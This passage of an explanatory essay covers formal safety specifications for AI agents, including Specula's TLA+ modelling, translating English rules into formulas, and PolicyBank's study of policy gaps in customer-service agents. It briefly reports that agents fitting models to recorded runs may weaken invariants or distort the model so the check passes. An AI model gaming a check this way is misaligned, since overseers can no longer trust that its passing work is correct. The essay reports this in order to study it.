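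*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to write TLA+ models of existing programs. It reports that the agents often leave out important behaviours and include states that the program never reaches. For well-known protocols, they also tend to write the textbook invariant even when the program deliberately departs from it. An agent that has to match recorded runs of the program may weaken the invariants or distort the model until they fit. Specula therefore requires both that the model allow the recorded runs and that model checking find no invalid states. A safety specification states what should happen, so recordings of what a system did can't settle whether the specification is right. Reviewers can instead test it on behaviours that people have already judged acceptable or unacceptable.

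### Rules in ordinary language

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution explain in ordinary English how the companies want their models to behave. Both rely on the model's judgement in many situations, so neither defines an exact set of behaviours, and no program can decide whether a new edition refines the previous one. No frontier developer appears to have published a formal safety specification for its own models. Tether comes closest, since some of its authors work at Google DeepMind and they published the formal policy, but they wrote it for two coding-agent benchmarks and it doesn't govern the company's models in general.

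A check can compare formal translations of rules written in English, but the result depends on the translator. Suppose one edition says "the agent may email colleagues" and the next says "the agent may email co-workers". If the translator takes "colleagues" to mean employees and "co-workers" to include contractors, the check will report a loosening that nobody intended. If the translator uses one variable for both words, the check will miss any real change in meaning. Developers can reduce the first risk by translating only the clauses that have changed. They can also have two translators work separately, then run a semantic diff to find cases where the translations disagree. The English leaves these cases open, and the specification's authors can decide them.

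The published tests are only indirect evidence of how often a language model would turn an English safety rule into the right formula. Specula's agents translate programs, which are already exact, and still make the mistakes described above. Event-B Agent starts from English requirements, but its high score depends on labels that its own language model supplied.

Even a perfect translation would preserve mistakes in the rule itself. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, define a policy gap as the set of cases in which the written policy and the intended one disagree. They found three recurring causes:

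- The wording is ambiguous about what it covers. An airline's rules promise insured customers a refund if they cancel "given health or weather reasons", but the airline also means to cover other unforeseen events.
- The rule omits an exception. A shop lets customers exchange an item only for a different option of the same product, but means to replace a broken item with an identical one.
- The rule links two things that should be independent. The airline offers compensation to customers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel their flight, but means to compensate those who keep their booking too.

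Choi and colleagues tested customer-service agents on such cases. Without a way to learn from corrections, Gemini 3 Pro completed 66% of the ordinary airline tasks but only 1% of those that involved a gap. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 62% and 30%. These figures don't show how common gaps are, because they built the set of gap tasks from tasks that four leading models had consistently failed. Where the benchmark's answer key contradicted the written rules, they inferred the intended policy from the key, which may have been wrong in some of those cases.

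In PolicyBank, a second language model rewrites the agent's notes on each rule after a developer explains what should have happened. This raised Gemini's result on the gap tasks from 1% to 74%. The result was 31% when the developer said only whether the agent had passed or failed, and 90% when people supplied the exact clarification.

The rewritten notes can also allow too much. After a correction to the refund rule, the agent accepted a voluntary cancellation that the airline did not mean to cover, and only a later correction excluded such cases. If the notes had been formulas, a refinement check on the first correction would have failed, and a semantic diff could have listed voluntary cancellations among the newly allowed refunds. Somebody who knew the airline's intentions could then have excluded voluntary cancellations before a customer asked for such a refund.
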